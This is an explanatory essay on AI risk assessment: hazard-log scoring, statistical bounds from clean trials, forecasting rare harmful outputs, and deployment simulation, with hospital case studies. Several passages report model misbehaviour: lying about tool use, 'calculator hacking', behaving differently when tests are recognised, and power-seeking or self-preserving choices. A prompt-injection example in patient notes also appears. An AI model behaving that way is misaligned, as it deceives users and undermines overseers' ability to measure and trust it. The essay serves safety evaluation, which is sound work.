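| 5 | Almost certain | Over 80% | Catastrophic | Over £1 million |

A department may also weight the scores. For an internal tool, it might give less weight to financial risks and more to whether people can challenge a decision. If a risk could have several outcomes, the team either weights them or uses the highest impact score.

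The toolkit includes an instruction to consider risks to physical and mental well-being, but its impact table has no row for injury or death. The table covers money, delays, staff turnover, complaints and reputation, among other things. The hospital would have to ask its own experts how to score an allergic reaction. The score of 4 in the invented entry assumes that most patients would recover. But more than 24 hours of downtime scores 5 in the toolkit, so the hospital would be ranking a patient's injury below a long software outage.

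Khlaaf uses a severity scale, based partly on a US military standard, that directly covers harm to people. Its highest category includes death and permanent total disability, and its lowest includes injuries with no long-term effects. A hospital would probably do better to use categories like these than to extend a table about money and complaints.

### One entry through three stages

The hospital's assistant omits an allergy and the doctor misses the omission in 1 of every 20,000 letters. The hospital could take "likelihood" to mean the chance of at least one such omission during a release stage. If each letter has a chance p of such an omission and the stage involves n letters, this likelihood is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

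| Stage | Letters | Average number of omissions | Chance of at least one | Likelihood score | Total with impact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ward | 500 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 1 | 4 |
| Whole hospital | 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 3 | 12 |
| Group of hospitals | 100,000 | 5 | 99% | 5 | 20 |
| Group of hospitals, with the allergy comparison | 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 3 | 12 |

The total rises from 4 to 20 even though the assistant makes the same proportion of mistakes throughout. In the last row, the software comparison cuts the rate tenfold, to 1 in 200,000, and lowers the total to 12. A larger release can therefore need better controls to keep the same score.

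This reading of likelihood is an assumption, because the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* doesn't specify the period or amount of use its percentages cover. Another team could read likelihood as the chance of an omission in a single letter, which is 0.005%. The hazard would then score 4 at every stage, and the hospital would never find a reason in the log to stop widening the release.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues define hazard probability for a given input, which is similar to counting per letter, while *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for estimating AI risk, defines risk as expected harm over a specified time horizon. A rate per letter is better for comparing two versions of the assistant, but to decide whether to widen access, the hospital needs to know what is likely to happen during the next stage. Whichever unit the hospital uses, the entry should give the number of letters or the period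 next to the score.

The likelihood and the impact should also refer to the same event. The calculation above combines the likelihood of an omission with the impact of an allergic reaction, but most omissions wouldn't cause one. Suppose 1 omission in 50 did. Over 100,000 letters, the chance of at least one reaction would be about 10%, so the likelihood score would be 2 and the total would be 8 instead of 20. A team might use the higher score as a precaution, but it should say so in the entry.

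The formula also treats each letter as independent, but a software update might hide an allergy field and cause errors in hundreds of letters in one morning. The team should give that cause a separate entry, because they can learn very little about it from a rate based on scattered mistakes.

Even the figure of 1 in 20,000 is uncertain, since a trial of 500 letters can't establish a rate that low. Khlaaf explains that engineers can't calculate the rate from an AI model's design, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), assessors choose a likelihood score using the available evidence, expert judgement and professional experience, rather than deriving it from a statistical function. Two careful teams could therefore give the same hazard different scores, and a reader could find out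 why only from the evidence field.

### How multiplied scores can mislead

Risk matrices are tables that combine likelihood and impact. Multiplying the two ranks can put risks in the wrong order. Ziosi and colleagues, citing Cox (2008) among others, warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

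Under the toolkit's financial bands, a smaller risk can score higher than a larger one. A 55% chance of losing £60,000 has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, for a score of 12. An 18% chance of losing £900,000 has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4, for a score of 8. But the average loss is £33,000 in the first case and £162,000 in the second, so a department that worked down the list by score would deal with the smaller risk first.

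Scoring rare catastrophes is a more serious problem. A 4% chance of disaster and a one-in-a-billion chance both get a likelihood score of 1, so both score 5 overall, even though the first is 40 million times more likely. An almost certain loss of £5,000 also scores 5. The highest impact band has no upper limit, so losses of £2 million and £2 billion get the same impact score.

Scoring with exact numbers instead of bands still leaves a problem with existential catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing one, its severity would appear to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is infinity, so a likely catastrophe and an extremely unlikely one would get the same score.

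They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this difficulty, because a risk owner can stop reducing a risk when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The owner can judge what one more precaution would achieve without putting a number on the total risk. This helps, but the owner still has to decide what the benefit is worth. If the harm has infinite severity, no cost is disproportionate to making it less likely, so the owner can apply the principle only by putting a finite value on preventing it.

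Scores also depend on how a team divides up its hazards. With 10,000 letters, the missing allergy scores 12. If the team instead made a separate entry for each of ten equally common types of allergy, each entry would have slightly less than a 5% chance of occurring and would score 4. Every entry would then look minor, although the assistant would be as dangerous as before.

Hazards that are each unlikely can also add up to a high risk across a whole log. Suppose a log contains 20 unrelated hazards, each with a 4% chance of occurring during a stage. Each counts as "rare", but there is a 56% chance that at least one will occur. Ziosi and colleagues found that laboratories mostly use their frameworks to judge whether each risk is acceptable on its own, and often don't explain how to judge the total. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a separate statement of the whole system's risk class, which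 at least means somebody has to consider the total.

A modest improvement is to record severity and frequency side by side instead of multiplying them. Khlaaf's matrix combines a number for severity with a letter for frequency, so 1E means a catastrophic but improbable hazard and 4A means a negligible but frequent one. Readers can see both judgements, whereas a product of 5 could mean either kind of hazard.

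Scores are still useful for sorting a long list of routine hazards, and arguing about them can reveal that two people have imagined different accidents. But a hospital shouldn't set aside a hazard that could kill someone just because its total score is low. It should discuss such hazards separately, using estimated rates and the number of patients exposed. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also allows different formats, including scores, matrices and probability distributions, as long as they are adequate.

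### Limits on acceptable risk

Scores rank hazards, but they don't establish whether the hospital should accept a risk. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* leaves that decision to a department's "risk appetite", which has five levels from "averse" to "eager". It calls for clearly defined and measurable levels, but its own examples use phrases such as "little chance", which two managers could easily interpret differently.

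Some older industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle to risks between those two figures.

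These limits specify the exposure, which the toolkit's percentages don't. If a fleet flew for 100 million hours and failed at the maximum allowed rate, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 10%. An airline that doubled its flying would know how the risk had changed. Also, the US aviation regulator sets the limit for catastrophic accidents, so a manufacturer can't relax it to get a new aircraft into service.

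A hospital could set a similar limit for its letter assistant, such as no more than one missing allergy in 200,000 letters. It could check this by counting omissions, although it would need many letters to be confident in the result. An AI laboratory can't do the same for the worst harms, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, because there is no long record of them from which to estimate a rate.

### Capability thresholds

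Most laboratories rely on capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe two ways of using them. Meta may stop development or decide not to release a model if it crosses certain thresholds, while Anthropic and OpenAI require stronger security and safety measures as capabilities increase.

A capability threshold doesn't account for how many people would try to misuse a model, how many would succeed, or how much damage they would do. A model just below the threshold stays below it whether 100 trusted testers or 100 million members of the public have access, although the chance that someone will misuse it is much higher with the public. In a staged release, a laboratory therefore needs another way to judge how much risk wider access will add.

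AI laboratories have often not defined how much risk they will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that company policies had neither well-defined limits on acceptable risk nor quantitative or semi-quantitative assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. Without such a definition, an outsider can check whether a laboratory followed its procedure but can't tell how much risk it decided to accept.

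Thresholds also need a safety margin, which the EU code requires. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests failing to bring out its full ability, and users getting around the safeguards. They found that companies often leave this margin out.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to connect capabilities to harm more directly. The method starts with a scenario, such as a cyberattack, and uses historical rates, incident reports and expert feedback to estimate each parameter for a world without language models. The next step is to estimate how much language models would add. The numbers may be rough, but a critic can challenge one estimate, such as the number of attackers, and see how much the result changes. The method works less well for a model escaping human control, because that scenario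 has no natural baseline without AI.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

There is a strong case for considering marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline. Suppose hospital doctors who write letters without AI omit an allergy from 1 letter in 10,000. Over 100,000 letters, they would omit an allergy from about ten, and the assistant would do so in about five. The assistant's hazard scores 20 in the log, but refusing to use the assistant would leave patients worse off. European transport regulation has a similar principle, GAMAB (its French initials), which requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the best existing one.

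A log entry should give marginal risk as both an absolute number and a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. For the hospital, "half as many omissions" is less informative than "five fewer omissions in 100,000 letters".

Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. Besides earlier and competing models, developers use human performance and earlier states of the world as baselines, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Results for the same release can differ greatly depending on the baseline, so a company that chooses its baseline after seeing the results can choose a flattering one.

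A moving baseline can hide a growing total even within one hospital. If the hospital approves any update that makes omissions at most 10% more frequent than in the version it replaces, eight updates at that limit will more than double the rate, from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 9,300. The assistant will then be worse than the doctors it was supposed to improve on, although every update passed. Ziosi and colleagues report that critics call this the "boiling frog" problem.

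*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify deployment decisions by the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available, but the next company can use Google DeepMind's model to make the same argument. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that if companies count the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

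The choice of baseline matters more for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm a model will eventually do, since people can fine-tune it afterwards and weaken its safeguards.

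*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable, but warns of exponential growth in total risk. It rejects basing open-weight release decisions on a comparison with the developer's previous open-weight release.

A hazard log can make this drift visible with little extra work. The hospital should keep the doctors' original omission rate in the entry permanently and compare every update with that rate as well as with the previous version. It should also record the expected number of omissions for the next stage, because even an assistant that is safer than the doctors will cause more harm in total if the hospital sends many more letters.

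## What a small release can show about a larger one

A team filling in a log entry for the next release stage needs to know how often each event occurs, and the obvious evidence comes from the stage that just ended. If testers have had 10,000 conversations with a model and nothing went wrong, the model is probably not dangerous in one conversation out of ten. It is much harder to tell whether the model is safe enough for everyone, because the next stage may be thousands of times larger.

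### What a clean trial rules out

The formula behind the missing-allergy scores, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to conversations. If each of n conversations independently has the same small chance p of a harmful event, the formula gives the chance of at least one event, because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n pass safely. If p is one in a million, a million conversations contain one event on average, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some batches of a million contain more than one event and others contain none.

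If a team observes no events in n independent trials, it can put an upper bound on the event rate p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no events, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After ten thousand clean conversations, the true rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000. The table shows what such bounds would mean for a service with ten million conversations a day.

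| Clean conversations in the trial | Upper bound on the rate | Events a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A trial with 10,000 conversations a day would take more than eight years to reach the last row, while the full service would take three days.

A trial with no events shows only that a rate above the bound would very likely have produced at least one. The true rate may still be zero, and the bound is not a forecast of it. If one event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to allow for one event needs a trial more than 50% longer to establish the same limit. The hospital that set a limit of one missing allergy in 200,000 letters would need 600,000 letters with no missing allergies.

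The rule can also be used to judge the size of a step. If a stage with no events is followed by one k times larger, the upper bound on the average number of events in the larger stage is about 3k, whatever the size of the first stage. That is about 30 events for a tenfold expansion and about 3,000 for a thousandfold one. A developer that expands in several smaller steps can stop after the first few events, but the release takes longer.

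Thirty rude replies may be tolerable, but thirty successful requests for help with a weapon would not be. Small releases measure common, mild faults well, but they can't rule out rare, catastrophic ones.

### When the bound is too low

The rule of three assumes that the trial consists of n separate, perfectly observed draws from the population that will later use the system. Real trials violate these assumptions in several ways, most of which make the model look safer than it is.

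Conversations with the same person may not be independent. Suppose 200 employees have 50 conversations each, for a total of 10,000. If the harm depends mostly on the person, as when the model reinforces a user's delusions, the effective sample size is 200 and the bound is 3/200, or 1.5% of users.

Missed events also loosen the bound. If reviewers notice only one harmful event in five, the chance that a conversation produces a recorded event is p/5, and the bound becomes 15/n. Ten thousand conversations with no recorded events would then be consistent with up to 15,000 events a day in the full service. A team can make this correction only if it knows what share of events its reviewers miss.

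Some harms also take months to appear. A person may gradually come to depend on a chatbot, or a patient may fall ill long after a wrong letter. If a harm takes three months to show, the number of conversations, n, should include only those that are at least three months old, and there are none at the end of a two-week trial.

Early users are rarely a random sample of later ones. A million harmless conversations with a developer's own staff would provide little evidence about the risk of fraud, and a longer trial with the same people wouldn't help. The developer has to give different people access or find another source of evidence.

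### Learning from near misses

A clean trial contains more information than the rule of three uses, because some of its conversations came closer than others to producing a dangerous answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this directly, defining a query's "elicitation probability" as the chance that a model's answer will show the behaviour in question. A thousand queries that all got safe answers may still have very different elicitation probabilities.

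Much of the danger in a large release comes from the few riskiest queries. Among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest is roughly a one-in-a-thousand query. A release with 100,000 queries will probably include some that are riskier than anything in the test, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate:

1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
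2. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
3. They fit a straight line through these points and extend it to rarer queries.

Jones and colleagues expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three known distributions. If that distribution is the Gumbel, the upper tail is approximately straight on this plot. They give an informal argument for the Gumbel, but the main support is that the line fits their data.

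An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. If the trend follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would then reach about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 1 in 60. Someone who repeatedly sent a query from that last group could get a dangerous answer within an afternoon, even though no test query had a probability close to that.

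### How accurate the extrapolation was

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a model write 100,000 queries per question that might draw out the answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of any single query drawing out the answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability that a query would produce one specific sentence containing the answer, rather than any useful reply. They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions.

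They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and so depends mainly on typical ones. Their own method uses only the riskiest queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extrapolation from the ten riskiest | Log-normal baseline |
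|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among misuse queries | 1.7 (about 50-fold) | 2.4 (about 235-fold) |
| Share of misuse queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 (about 6-fold) | 3.7 (about 4,500-fold) |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 (about 20-fold) | 2.5 (about 330-fold) |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 (about 1.1-fold) | 0.12 (about 1.3-fold) |

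The average error of 50-fold conceals a wide spread. In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been off by much more. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

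In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold, for releases of up to 10,000 queries. The method also predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later query did.

The largest expansion in the paper's tests was about a thousandfold. The paper says the method should work for billions of queries, but nobody has checked this, and extrapolating that far from a line through ten points can produce large errors. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. A real attacker who finds a promising query will reword it, repeat it and share it, so the next thousand queries won't be random draws from the old distribution.

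### Estimating a rare answer cheaply

Estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of answers to one query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling, a standard method that makes rare events common and then corrects for the change. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collects answers from this unsafe version, and uses another model to judge which are harmful. It then weights each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

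Suppose, for simplicity, that a query has only one harmful answer. The original model gives it once in 100,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Five hundred answers from the unsafe version will include about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The weights add up to about 0.005, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 100,000, the correct rate for the original model. Five hundred answers from the original model would almost certainly include no harmful ones.

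Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and got similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their experiments also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer to each. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

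Small changes in wording also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt at trickery. Rewording one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A tester who tries only one phrasing may therefore miss a hazard that users will find just by wording the request differently.

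To get from single queries to a release, Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries will be riskier than some threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of τ or less, the chance is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

This is again the formula for at least one event, but p is now the share of queries above the threshold. If 1 query in 10,000 has more than a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, a release with 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including such a query, and a release with 100,000 is almost certain to include one.

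They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst risk among the other 70% quite accurately. This was a fairly easy test, since they seem to have split the rewordings at random, which would put versions of the same request in both groups. The formula also can't extrapolate by itself. If no test query exceeds the threshold, the estimated F is 1, and the predicted chance of exceeding the threshold is zero for a release of any size. A team would then need the rule of three or a fitted tail like Jones and colleagues'.

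Outside testers can't use the method on most commercial models because it requires the weights. Angell and colleagues studied only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. The judging model can also make mistakes.

### Replaying real conversations

Both forecasting methods need test queries that resemble real use. A developer with an older model already in service has many of these. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays them. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and an audit searches for kinds not on the list. After release, the same graders count the misbehaviour in the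 new model's real conversations, so OpenAI can check its forecasts. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had started using the method in its pre-release safety reviews.

Williams and colleagues tested the simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. Forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

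The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much less consistent. The table gives incidents per 100,000 replies for a selection of categories.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
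| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted that it would become rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was the only new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of from the period. Their audit did detect it when they ran it retrospectively on GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, so finding a hazard is evidently a separate problem from estimating its frequency.

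Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that simulation would predict them better than assuming that every rate stayed the same as the previous model's. The results didn't support this hypothesis. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is a partial defence, because a developer can't know in advance which rates will change. But a developer that assumed no change would have missed the threefold rise in lying about tools, which the simulation predicted almost exactly.

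Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated software and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

Copying the service is hardest when a model uses tools, since letting an unreleased model send real messages or delete real files could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. In an experiment using about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses. When the second model had no extra information, a third model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model had the original session, a copy of the code, records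 of past tool responses and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

Replay has another advantage over conventional tests, because models often recognise conventional tests and may behave differently in them. A detector classified at least 98.9% of sessions from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

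Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is still low enough to separate common misbehaviour from rare.

### Simulating the customers

A company launching a new kind of service may have few suitable conversations to replay, but it can use a language model to simulate customers instead. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Nubank, a bank with a large customer-service operation in Brazil. The simulator gives each simulated customer a goal and a way of talking. It also generates the responses of the bank's systems, so no real account is at risk.

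One study compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an assistant that handles card deliveries. Average failure scores in simulation correlated well with those in real use, and they ranked the versions better than scores from a simpler simulator without planned scenarios. But four versions are very few for a correlation, and some of the co-authors work for the company that sells the simulator. The scores covered problems such as failed card replacements and long-winded replies, not rare serious harms. Even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones, 250 conversations without a serious harm would, by the rule of three, leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of such harms.

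Nubank uses the simulator to choose between candidates, then tests the chosen one on real customers. This is sensible because a simulator can rule out an obviously worse version without exposing anyone to it, even if the failure rates it estimates are wrong.

### How far replay can see

Even a realistic replay covers only a sample of conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, as the first formula shows. An audit may also miss a failure that appears only once. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was about 20/n, or roughly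 0.003%, rather than 3/n. They found no new kinds, but at 10 million conversations a day, a misbehaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 290 times a day.

Skewing the sample towards risky conversations and then correcting for the skew, much as Angell and colleagues do with answers, could find rarer failures, but only in conversations that people have already had. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files, and they warn that their results do not cover a model that can suddenly do much more than its predecessor. OpenAI encountered such a case in 2026, when employees began using a model trained for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that even limited internal use produced failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, and that the company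 paused access.

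## How hazards change with users, tools and setting

A model's hazards depend on who uses it, what other systems it is connected to and what people do with its output. All of these can change while the model stays the same, so a hospital can find that its hazard log is wrong a year after finishing it.

Retraining a model or releasing a new version can change how it answers the same question, so the old test results may no longer apply. When only the setting changes, the test results are still correct, but they may not cover the hazards that now matter. A developer knows when it has updated a model and can tell its customers, but it usually doesn't know when a hospital has connected the model to a new database.

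### How an unchanged model becomes more dangerous

The simplest change is a new group of users. The hospital's doctors can usually tell when a dose in a draft letter is impossible. If the hospital lets patients ask the same assistant about their medicines, the assistant may give wrong doses no more often than before, but most patients won't recognise them.

A model's warnings can become less useful in a new setting, even if the model is as accurate as before. Suppose a model detects 80% of patients with an infection and gives a false alarm for 10% of those without it. On a ward where one patient in ten has the infection, it will give 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients. On a ward where one in a hundred has it, the model will give 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and the nurses will probably start ignoring the alarms. Accuracy may also fall if the new ward has kinds of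 patients who were missing from the training data.

New tools and permissions let a model act on its mistakes. Suppose someone hides text in a patient's notes that tells the model to send the record to an outside address. If the model can only write drafts, the worst result is a strange letter, which the doctor deletes. If it can also send email, it might leak the record before anyone reads the draft.

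Integrating a system into a workflow can remove a check that nobody had recognised as one. A family doctor who reads the hospital's letter might query an odd dose. If the practice installs software that copies the medicines list straight into its prescribing system, nobody reads the dose before it enters the patient's record, and the hospital may never learn that the software was installed.

People also rely on a model more as they get used to it. In the earlier example, the hospital's doctors caught four of the five dangerous errors in each week's 1,000 letters. If a year of mostly good drafts makes them less careful and they catch only two, three dangerous letters will go out each week instead of one. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this, because its error rate hasn't changed.

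AI systems can pass mistakes to each other. A hospital's discharge letter might say that nobody recorded an allergy during the patient's stay, and the family doctor's AI might shorten this to "no allergies". At the next admission, the hospital's AI might repeat that summary. A doctor who checked would find two records that agree, although both come from the same error.

### The Epic sepsis model

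The best-known case of a medical model performing worse than its developer reported is a sepsis predictor from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. Epic developed it with data from three health systems. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

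Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the study's alarm threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alarm for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alarms were for patients with sepsis.

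The new hospital may not explain the whole difference, because Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it also implies that a hospital can't rely on the developer's figures without doing that tuning.

Epic has since revised the model. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company was advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the older version at Michigan again. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but only 53% of the time when they counted only those made before the first order for a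 blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. Rismani and colleagues had identified the same hazard in the Dutch hospital's sepsis project by analysing how people collected the data.

### Prostate biopsies in three NHS trusts

In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) began with the setting in which three UK health service trusts were introducing Paige Prostate Suite, which analyses digital images of prostate biopsies. One module marks slides that may contain cancer. Another suggests a Gleason score, which grades how aggressive the cancer looks. All three trusts used the same fixed algorithm. US regulators had approved the first module only for checking a diagnosis that a pathologist had already made. Its UK marking also let pathologists consult it as they read the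 slide, and the trusts used it this way.

The team first mapped the clinical workflow. A clinician takes the biopsies, the laboratory prepares and scans them, and Paige analyses the images. The pathologist can click an "AI button" to see the result, then makes the final diagnosis. A second diagram showed the software connections. The team applied the guidewords "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect" to the first diagram to find hazards, and to the second to find technical causes. It identified eight hazards and rated them with the existing controls in place:

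| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Paige marks a benign slide as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Paige detects cancer but highlights a benign spot | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| The map of suspicious tissue leaves out some cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| The map includes benign tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
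| The map marks only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| The Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| The result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The clearest example of a danger created by the setting comes from a hospital that didn't want Paige to have patients' identities. Its software removes them before sending the images and matches the results to the patients afterwards. This protects privacy but could attach one patient's result to another. The hospital's IT specialists added a unique link for each patient to prevent this. Jia and colleagues judged that the overall risk was unchanged, because the extra step added a danger as well as a control.

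The other two trusts connected Paige differently, one by linking it to a specimen-tracking system and the other by exporting images every day and uploading them to the cloud. Pathologists who move between separate screens have more chances to match a slide with the wrong patient, so the same algorithm may be riskier in one hospital than in another.

Jia and colleagues also compared their list with the developer's hazard log. Four of their eight hazards were more precise versions of one general entry in the log about false grading or measurement. The researchers attribute the disagreement over Gleason scores to the use of the two modules together. The three map hazards came from a display that wasn't in the US-approved version, so they reflect a change to the product. The researchers claim to have found hazards that developers can't identify. The matching problem supports that claim, but it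 is therefore too strong for most of the list.

The ratings are expert judgements because the team had no data on how often each event occurred. Probability refers to Paige's errors before a pathologist intervenes, while severity refers to the effect on the patient's care, so the two don't describe the same event. Two of the seven co-authors worked for Paige.

One hazard's severity rating depends heavily on the pathologists' habits. In an earlier study, before Paige had the map, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the system highlighted the wrong spot. Jia and colleagues now rate this hazard as negligible because the map shows the other suspicious areas, but they say they would have to raise the rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the tissue.

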